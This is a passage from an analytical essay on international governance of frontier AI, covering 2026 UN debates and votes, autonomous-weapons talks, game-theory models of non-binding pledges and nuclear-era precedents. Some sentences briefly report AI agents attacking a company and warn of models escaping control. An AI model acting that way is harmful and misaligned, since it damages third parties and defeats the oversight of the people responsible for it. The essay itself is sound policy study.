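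This argument has some merit, because a regulator that can't evaluate a frontier model will either approve it without scrutiny or ban it for poor reasons, and few governments have the staff to evaluate one. But it supports building more shared knowledge, and seven months earlier the United States had voted against appointing the members of a panel whose only job is to provide that knowledge.

Kratsios also warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This worry about drift probably explains better than anything else he said why the United States signed neither the September Call nor the Paris AI declaration. If Washington expects non-binding texts to lead to binding rules, it will take little comfort from a joint letter's lack of legal obligation. The US delegation had made the same argument in late 2025, when it voted against a resolution on military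 AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it feared starting down a path towards "a global governance regime". It had supported a similar resolution in 2024, before Trump replaced Joe Biden.

China took the opposite position in the Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. According to the Russian technology site CNews, he also accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and digital hegemony. China has argued since 2023 that the UN should be the main place for AI rules, and that developing countries should have an equal say in them and better access to the technology. It has also promoted its own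 World AI Cooperation Organization.

It is hard to tell how much China would accept in practice, because it can call for UN rules at little risk while the United States is sure to block them. The speech is better evidence that China wants developing countries' support than of what inspections it would allow in its laboratories. China's emphasis on access and equality may also be part of why it did not sign the September Call, which offers poorer countries scientific capacity and trusted evaluation but contains nothing about sharing the models themselves. This is a guess, since China may simply have disliked joining a text that mostly Western governments had drafted.

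The company heads asked for more international cooperation than the US government was offering. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also asked for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

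Anthropic's Dario Amodei made three suggestions, which dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) also reports:

- "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology, along with ways for states to verify what others are doing
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with international reporting of serious incidents

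Amodei's first suggestion would probably change the law the least, though it sounds the most ambitious. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons, with or without AI. The convention lacks verification, so his second suggestion would add more.

Other speakers disagreed with the two companies about where the danger lies. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry" of power between a few companies or countries and everybody else, and defended open-source models as a remedy. His company had used a Chinese model to fend off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all wanted better incident reporting, which suggests it would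 be among the easier things for states to agree on. The meeting was only a briefing, and the Council took no decision.

### A separate channel between Washington and Beijing

On 24 September, the day after the Council met, Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump said the two countries would hold important discussions on AI, and Xi said both were responsible for keeping the technology under human control. A day later the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, the Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

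The US government accepted an arrangement on AI with its main rival in the same week that it rejected governance through the UN, so it does not object to every international arrangement on AI. The bilateral channel involves two governments and no outside institution, and Washington can leave it at any time. It also covers incidents, the subject on which the speakers in the Council agreed most. This is awkward for the countries behind the September Call, because the two states whose companies matter most have begun discussing frontier risks without any other country taking part.

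### Why 57 states voted against the Russian draft

On 24 November 2026, the Second Committee approved a draft resolution proposed by Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Its title, as given by 72news.ru, refers to supporting the functioning of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In its 13 points, the sponsors affirmed the UN's central role in discussing non-military AI and called for developing countries to have wider access to the technology. They also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

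EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) relays the UN's own press release, which gives 79 votes for, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Russian media, following the state news agency TASS, report the same votes for and against but only 42 abstentions. The higher figure is probably correct because it means 183 states took part, in line with the 183 and 184 that took part in votes on sandstorms and trade at the same session. With 42 abstentions, five states would have had to skip the AI vote in particular. However, the trade vote also had 47 abstentions, so that number may have been copied from it by mistake.

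The 79 supporters were a minority of the UN's members, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count towards the result. A year earlier, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record (2025), only Argentina and the United States had voted against the committee's text on digital technology, and only Israel had abstained.

Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar were among those in favour. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the rules for AI. Mexico added that everyone should respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

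The opponents had different complaints. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and would influence a separate UN digital policy process (presumably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact) before real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, while Britain noted that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted no. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

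Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that Western states had rejected a simple text and were using pretexts to delay important decisions. He had a point about the wording, since a sentence quoted in the newspaper Kommersant, on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, closely matches one in the US-led resolution of March 2024. But there was also a real procedural issue, because a new resolution on how to support the Panel and the Dialogue could have reopened their rules just before the review. Both bodies had existed for barely a year, under rules that all members had accepted.

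Russia's sponsorship probably mattered more than either. Few European governments would want to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine, regardless of the text.

This vote is therefore a poor guide to support for AI governance. Norway, Canada and Australia had signed the September Call, urging UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution. Two months later they voted with the United States, which wants no such institution, against a text affirming the UN's role. China and India, which had not signed the Call, voted for the text. The vote does show that states can widely support the UN as a place to discuss AI and still divide over whose draft to adopt. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

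Russia's support for a UN role in AI does not extend to military AI, which the draft excludes. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against the First Committee's resolution on military AI, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the Assembly adopted a text on the risks of AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 118 votes to 9. The United States voted against it, and the UN's summary lists Russia, France, Israel and North Korea among the other opponents.

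### The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The UN's longest attempt at binding rules for AI is also about weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Not all such weapons use AI, but AI can make them harder to predict. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. States disagree about whether they need a new treaty with specific prohibitions.

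Most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its parties add rules through separate protocols, which already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal group of government experts. By 2019 they had agreed on non-binding principles, including that international law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

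The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding measures at the review conference of December 2021. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* also names Russia, which did not want to commit itself in advance. The US delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would help clarify what international law requires. Washington was thus offering non-binding texts on military AI as the alternative to a treaty, but four years later it was voting against such texts too.

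The parties next told their experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. Progress was slow. The parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. But the experts adopted a text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced it as an agreement among 128 states.

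Large majorities in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had been asking for more. First Committee resolutions on the subject won 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026, and the request became firmer over that time. The 2025 resolution, as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), urged the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". By 2026, according to the Red Cross, states were calling for an instrument to be negotiated. The number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text also grew, from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 by August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

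The parties met for their next review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of that year. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting formal negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian, Russia obstructed the talks most actively, dragging them out until the early hours of 21 November.

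The conference ended in a compromise. The experts have two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The talks continue in the meantime, and the parties should elaborate a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. 72news.ru's claim that the UN had put off discussing the subject until 2028 is therefore misleading.

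Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

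Nakamitsu is right that elaborating an instrument goes further than listing its elements. But the states that prevented a negotiating mandate in 2026 can use the same consensus rule to prevent a binding protocol in 2028, and none has promised not to do so.

Support for a treaty also shrank as the commitment became more concrete. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. In November, about 100 backed binding rules, and seven sponsored the proposal to start negotiating them. Some of the difference arises because about 65 UN members are outside the convention, and because states can support a proposal without sponsoring it. Still, the number of yes votes in the Assembly overstates how many governments will press for a treaty when there is one to negotiate.

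Supporters could take the talks elsewhere. After the 2021 conference, campaigners called the convention a dead end and suggested that willing states agree among themselves first and then press the rest. In a forum without a consensus rule, Russia, Israel and the United States could not block a treaty. They could still refuse to join it, and their weapons are among those the treaty would most need to cover.

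## What theory predicts about promises that do not bind

Governments cooperate through informal agreements more often than through treaties, according to *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991). A treaty makes a promise more believable, because a state that ratifies one stakes its reputation on keeping it. But Lipson argues that governments often want less visible and more equivocal promises, which let them agree quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, and change or abandon the deal later. Informal agreements can also cover major issues, as did the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

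SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, shows why a leader might prefer a promise that does not bind. The United States never ratified the treaty and President Ronald Reagan disliked it, but in May 1982 he said his government "would not undercut" it as long as the Soviets did the same. He needed no Senate vote and could drop the policy whenever he chose. The drawback was that he did not make clear which parts of the treaty he would observe.

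*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) summarises the work of Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who expect states to prefer softer texts when there are many parties, the facts about the problem are uncertain, ratification looks difficult or the gains would be uneven. They expect binding rules where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be tempting and harmful. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, so this theory alone doesn't determine which form governments should choose.

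Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that penalties between states are wasteful. A domestic fine moves money from one party to another, but trade sanctions usually hurt both sides. States may therefore accept a softer text that deters fewer violations, because they lose less when a violation happens.

### When a letter changes nothing

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a more exact answer. Suppose two states, A and B, can each either restrain their most dangerous AI development or race ahead. The invented numbers below show how much each state values each outcome, with A's value first.

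| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both restrained, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

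If the two governments sign a letter promising restraint, the numbers in the table stay the same, so both still race. To change the result, somebody has to make racing less attractive. Let *p* be the probability that others detect a racing state, and *F* the penalty it then suffers. On average, racing now costs *pF*:

- against a state that restrains, racing pays 4 − *pF* and restraint pays 3
- against a state that races, racing pays 1 − *pF* and restraint pays 0

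In both cases, restraint is at least as good as defecting once *pF*, the chance of detection times the penalty, reaches 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if the chance of detection is one in two, but if the chance is one in ten, the penalty has to be 10, which is more than twice the most a state can win in this game.

The formula does not include legal status. A treaty that nobody can verify has a *p* close to zero, so it fails just as the letter does. A political promise could work if others can see a breach and are willing to punish it. Making a promise binding helps only if it raises *p* or *F*, and if Lipson is right about reputation, it often raises *F*. Breaking a letter also causes some embarrassment, but if that lowers a state's payoff by only 0.5 on average, both states still race.

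States also deal with each other repeatedly, so one can punish another's cheating by returning to racing. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races in every later round. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cheating then brings no net gain if the state values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if later rounds matter. A government that believes a short burst of racing would give it a permanent lead in AI has little reason to fear retaliation.

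### When a letter can tip the outcome

Now change two of the values, so that shared restraint is worth more than racing alone.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to restrain itself if it expects B to do the same, and to race if it expects B to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side wants to restrain itself but needs assurance that the other will too.

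Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint gives A an average payoff of 4*q*, and racing gives 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *q* is one half or more. If A puts the probability at 40 percent, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so A races. If a letter raises A's estimate to 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so A chooses restraint even though nobody has threatened a penalty.

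Mild embarrassment also has a larger effect here. If it reduces the payoff from racing by an average of 0.5, which is too little to matter in the prisoner's dilemma, the necessary *q* falls from one half to one quarter.

But the letter has to be credible, which is difficult because even a state that secretly plans to race has a good reason to sign it. That state gets 3 if its rival believes the letter and restrains, but only 1 if its rival races too. Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law is sufficient for simple coordination problems, because everyone learns from a shared text what to expect of the others. Their argument is convincing for choosing a common format for incident reports, where nobody gains by misleading anyone. In the assurance game, a government would probably also have to do something that a racing state would avoid, such as letting outsiders into its laboratories.

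It also matters who signs. Norway's signature on the September Call tells Beijing nothing about what Washington will do.

A government also may not know which game its rival thinks it is playing. A rival that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race regardless of what it has signed, unless it fears a penalty. So if A thinks there is a less than even chance that B believes it is in an assurance game, no letter can raise *q* to one half.

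### Which game frontier AI resembles

Legal scholars have mostly assumed that states face a prisoner's dilemma. Shaffer and Pollack cite a search of a legal database that found more than 3,000 articles mentioning the prisoner's dilemma and only 121 mentioning the assurance game, a gap that reflects academic habits more than international politics.

The argument for treating AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma is that a lead in AI could bring lasting military and economic power. The US delegate who opposed the UN's scientific panel described AI in similar terms. A government that believes this will prefer racing while others hold back to a situation where everyone holds back.

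On the other view, a country gains little by racing while its rivals hold back, because a model that escapes control may harm the country that built it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked another company based in the United States. If this danger is large enough, a government would prefer to hold back as long as its rivals did too.

Public appeals for joint restraint are poor evidence for either view. Both sides prefer shared restraint to a shared race in both games, so Xi Jinping's remarks on human control and the technology executives' calls for a slower pace fit either one. Three kinds of evidence would be more informative:

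- What a government does when it believes its rival has slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up, and in an assurance game it slows down too.
- Whether governments disclose safety information without first getting something in return. This makes sense in an assurance game, where it can persuade the other side to restrain, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it brings no benefit.
- How long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy a new model within months, racing alone is worth less.

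Theory's prediction probably depends on the risk. Governments have little to gain from letting terrorists build biological weapons or from losing control of their own AI systems, so those risks look more like the assurance game. Competition for military and economic advantage looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. The same training run can produce both the danger and the advantage, which makes it hard to negotiate about one without the other.

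Neither game covers disagreement about the terms, a problem that Shaffer and Pollack think international lawyers neglect. Two states may both want common testing standards, but each may want the standards its own companies already meet, and more inspections would not settle that disagreement.

### How far signatures help when capable states stay out

With more than two countries, some can benefit from the others' restraint without joining. Suppose restraint costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If ten countries all restrain, each gains 6.5. With five signatories, each gains 1.5, but a country that left while the other four continued would gain 4. With four, each gains 0.5. If one of them left, the other three would lose money and the agreement would collapse, so the country that left would gain nothing. The agreement is therefore stable at four signatories,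 even if there are a hundred countries.

Barrett (1994) studied this problem with two more elaborate models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. The agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no outside authority can make a country join or comply, so staying in must be in each member's interest. In both models, when many countries share the resource, agreements can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

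For frontier AI, which countries sign matters more than how many. Only a few states host leading developers, which should make an agreement among them easier than a climate treaty. But it also means that no other country can substitute for the two most important, the United States and China. Signatures from a hundred countries with no frontier developer would not change the race between those two, and could make it slightly worse if companies moved risky work out of the signatory countries.

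Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. One method is to restrict trade with countries that stay out, though he warns that strong restrictions may not be credible or legitimate. He prefers to divide the climate problem into separate, linked agreements, such as one for each gas. The same approach to AI would favour narrow agreements on incident reports or biological weapons, which more states might join, over a single agreement covering every issue.

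The signatories of the September Call have some leverage over absent countries. They could refuse to let companies sell untested models in their markets, and the Netherlands could restrict exports by ASML, the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Call does not ask governments to do either, and doing so would bring a dispute with Washington or Beijing that many of them would rather avoid. Without such pressure, the signatories can influence the United States and China only through persuasion.

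### High compliance and shallow promises

If every signatory had kept its word a few years from now, that would be less impressive than it sounds, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were responding to scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states generally comply with their agreements despite very little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

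Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but not that the treaties are the reason. They compare measuring compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break. This creates a selection problem, since states tend to sign what they already meant to do, and high compliance therefore need not show that a treaty had an effect.

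The depth of an agreement matters instead. Downs and colleagues define depth as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth requires enforcement, they model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To sustain a 5 percent cut, the threatened punishment must last two periods. Even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern matches the prisoner's dilemma above, where a larger temptation requires a larger *pF*.

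Some real agreements fit the theory that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. SALT II allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so Reagan's promise not to undercut it may have constrained him little. In the 1990s, governments made deeper trade commitments and strengthened the penalties for breaking them at the same time.

The late Cold War treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic weapons are some evidence against the theory, because they made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows what would have happened without the treaties. That is reasonable for the later two, but less convincing for the intermediate-range missile treaty, which dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If every deep agreement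 without enforcement is attributed to unusual circumstances, the theory becomes very hard to refute.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) presents the managerial school's case. It came out three years before the critique but answers part of it. Chayes and Chayes argue that states often break rules without having decided that cheating would benefit them. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or conditions may have changed. Threats do not fix these problems, but technical help and clearer rules might. They also think a treaty should aim for an acceptable overall level of compliance rather than perfection, and that nobody can prove empirically whether states generally comply. This last point is also a problem for the managerial school, which presented good compliance as an empirical finding.

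Their best argument, as applied to AI, concerns openness. They write, in a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, that a high chance of discovery "reduces the expected benefits rather than increasing the costs" of a violation. In the first game above, a state that races alone gets 4, partly because the other state is slow to notice. If the other state noticed at once and responded, that value might fall below 3, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Openness could therefore allow a letter to work where it would otherwise be useless.

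Both schools can cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limits three to thirty times over. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. A tank is much easier to check than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the managerial school. But as Downs and colleagues point out, ports could also detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. For AI, the equivalent would be a safety measure that inspectors can see, backed by countries that can keep a model out of their markets.

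Downs and colleagues also think that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, a concession that helps the sponsors of joint letters. They prefer to study enforcement because governments know how to increase it, while nobody knows much about how to change ideas on purpose.

### Declarations that build norms

The games above treat the payoffs as fixed. Constructivists, whose work Shaffer and Pollack review, think that states partly learn what they want by dealing with one another, and that declarations can help change their ideas. A text that nobody can enforce may suit this process, because governments can discuss it openly without worrying about lawsuits. Over time, a government that once saw releasing untested AI systems as a competitive advantage might come to see it as disreputable.

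Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes how a norm, meaning a shared standard of proper behaviour, can spread among governments. Committed people promote the norm and persuade some governments to adopt it. After a tipping point, other governments follow, largely because they want to be seen as respectable members of the group. Eventually most people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. That would be about 64 of the UN's members, whereas the September Call began with 20 countries.

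They also argued that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. For frontier AI, these are the United States and China. Absent parties therefore pose a similar problem in the norm-building theory and in Barrett's, although the norm-building theory allows more time and more ways to bring them in. A government's own citizens, companies and scientists can also put pressure on it, and may cite a foreign declaration that its leaders refused to sign.

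### Declarations that compete with other rules

Declarations can also weaken binding rules. Shaffer and Pollack argue that earlier writers saw non-binding texts either as substitutes for treaties or as steps towards them, and overlooked governments that use such declarations to undermine rules they dislike.

One of Shaffer and Pollack's examples is trade in films. In the trade talks that ended in the 1990s, the United States wanted open markets and the European Union wanted an exception for culture. Neither fully won. European countries adopted a declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a worldwide one in 2001. A UNESCO convention followed in 2005, with only the United States and Israel opposed. It imposes few real duties, but it affirms states' right to protect their own culture, which gives them something to cite in a trade dispute.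 Shaffer and Pollack believe this was the aim, but do not claim it has succeeded.

The United States has used binding trade rules to resist a non-binding principle. UN texts of 1982 and 1992 supported the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious environmental harm. When the European Union relied on the principle in disputes at the World Trade Organization, the United States opposed it, and the judges declined to decide whether it had become customary law. A principle can therefore remain in declarations for decades while a powerful state resists it in other forums.

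Shaffer and Pollack conclude from such cases that soft and binding texts tend to support each other when powerful states agree. When those states disagree about who gains, each takes its proposals to the forum that suits it best, and the texts conflict. They also suspect that the optimistic studies relied too heavily on cases where the United States and the European Union already agreed. Frontier AI so far looks more like a case where powerful states disagree, with China promoting its own AI organisation and the United States rejecting a UN role.

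A letter might also displace a binding rule if governments used it as an excuse not to regulate, or if companies offered a voluntary text in place of regulation. The disputes over films and precaution do not show this, because states were openly fighting over rules in both. If a government dropped or delayed a planned law and cited the letter as its reason, that would be evidence of displacement.

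### Predictions to test

These theories disagree about what should happen after a text such as the September Call:

- If the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, states with frontier developers will not change course after signing a letter. A treaty without verification or penalties will do no better.
- If the assurance game is right, those states will hold back once they have credible information about each other, even without penalties.
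- If Downs and his co-authors are right, compliance will be highest where texts ask for least. As demands grow, either enforcement or violations will grow with them.
- If the managerial school is right, clearer rules, technical help and openness will reduce violations even where penalties stay the same.
- If Barrett's argument applies, texts without the United States and China will not slow frontier development unless the signatories restrict access to their markets or to chips.
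- If declarations build norms, more states will sign, later texts will use firmer wording, and governments that stayed out will begin to justify their conduct by the same standards.
- If Shaffer and Pollack are right, continued disagreement between Washington and Beijing will produce rival texts in different forums, and vague wording wherever both sign.

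## Past declarations that were followed by binding rules or changed conduct

Five cases that predate AI diplomacy provide a first test of these theories: nuclear energy, outer space, driftnet fishing, landmines and the ozone layer. This section uses them because law or conduct changed after the first text in each, so they cannot show how often declarations succeed.

A binding rule that follows a declaration was not necessarily caused by it. The declaration may have led to the rule, or the same governments may have wanted the rule all along and found the declaration quicker to finish. It is some evidence of influence if negotiators reused the declaration's text, and better evidence if a government that had opposed the declaration later changed its conduct.

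### Eisenhower's speech and the atomic agency

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an "international atomic energy agency" under the UN in a speech to the General Assembly, quoted in the University of Vienna's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech, 1953*. He suggested that all nuclear nations hand over weapons-grade uranium and other materials to the agency, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). The agency could then share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as farming.

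A more ambitious American plan had failed in 1946, and Eisenhower asked for less. In the speech, which the Eisenhower Library publishes as *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he said one advantage of his proposal was that work could begin without a worldwide inspection system, because he expected any attempt to set one up to cause friction and suspicion. The agency he proposed is nevertheless now best known for its inspections.

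The speech created no obligation, but Eisenhower led the country with the most nuclear material and expertise, and his diplomats organised the negotiations. The Soviet Union at first refused to take part unless states also renounced the use of nuclear weapons, then joined anyway. A conference at UN headquarters approved the agency's founding treaty, its statute, in October 1956. The statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, three years and seven months after the speech.

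The store of donated uranium proposed for the International Atomic Energy Agency hardly came about, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Inspection became the agency's more important job. Its statute gives inspectors access to the places, records and people involved in a project, but only if the agency supplied the project or the states concerned asked for inspections. A country could therefore join the agency without accepting any inspections.

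The rival explanation is that Washington needed something of this kind whether or not Eisenhower gave a speech. The Soviet Union and Britain had already tested nuclear weapons, so American secrecy was not stopping their spread. American companies also wanted to sell reactors abroad, and the US government would have needed some way to check what the buyers did. But it could have relied on bilateral agreements alone, and it signed dozens of them. Commercial interest explains the checks better than it explains a shared institution with the Soviet Union as a founding member. The speech probably deserves much of the credit for that institution.

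The effect on conduct was mixed. Exports of civilian nuclear technology also spread the means of making weapons. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it.

### From the Irish resolution to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

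Ireland had far less to bargain with than Eisenhower. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. According to an Irish diplomatic note in the collection of the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the General Assembly passed his 1959 and 1960 texts without a dissenting vote. *Prevention of the wider dissemination of nuclear weapons* (UN General Assembly, 1960) won 68 votes, with 26 abstentions, and called only for temporary, voluntary restraint.

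In 1961 Aiken asked for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to give others control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report by the Irish delegate Seán Ronan, describes how Ireland won support for this proposal. Irish diplomats showed drafts to the main governments beforehand. To satisfy the Soviet Union, they moved the mention of inspection from the resolution's requests to its preamble. France would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish diplomats arranged for the Assembly to adopt the resolution by acclamation, which it did on 4 December.

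The Irish also left out issues likely to divide member states. Sweden had proposed an inquiry into whether countries without nuclear weapons would refuse to host an ally's. The proposal passed by 58 votes to 10, with 23 abstentions, but the United States, Britain and several of their NATO allies voted against it. The Irish text did not address hosting. Ronan writes that the Irish also considered naming a forum for the treaty negotiations but decided against it.

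These omissions won unanimous support but postponed the hardest dispute. The United States was considering a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union saw as a way of giving West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. The two governments could not agree on a treaty until the United States dropped the fleet plan in the mid-1960s.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, more than eight years after the Irish resolution. An Indian delegate had warned in 1961 that if a treaty had to wait for general disarmament, more countries might build nuclear weapons in the meantime. Governments negotiated the treaty separately from general disarmament, but China still tested its first bomb in 1964. China and France joined the treaty only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

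Ireland was the first country to ratify the treaty, whose first two articles follow the Irish design of one set of promises for nuclear states and a matching set for the rest. Aiken therefore probably supplied the formula, but it is much less clear that he gave the superpowers their reason to negotiate. Ronan notes that both had already mentioned the problem in their 1961 disarmament proposals. The Cuban missile crisis and the Chinese test then gave them stronger reasons to act than any resolution could. Without Ireland, they would probably have negotiated a treaty on similar terms, perhaps with less sympathy from smaller states.

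Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John Kennedy feared in 1963, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty.

The treaty also transformed the atomic agency by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all its nuclear material, under a separate agreement whose standard form dates from 1971. Inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited.

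The agency's board then affirmed that inspectors could look for undeclared material. In 1997 it approved a model for a further agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Each state decides whether to accept it, and more than 140 have done so. When politicians propose an atomic agency for AI, as Støre did, they presumably mean one with these later powers. Those powers took 44 years to develop, and some came only after a serious failure.

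### Space principles that became a treaty

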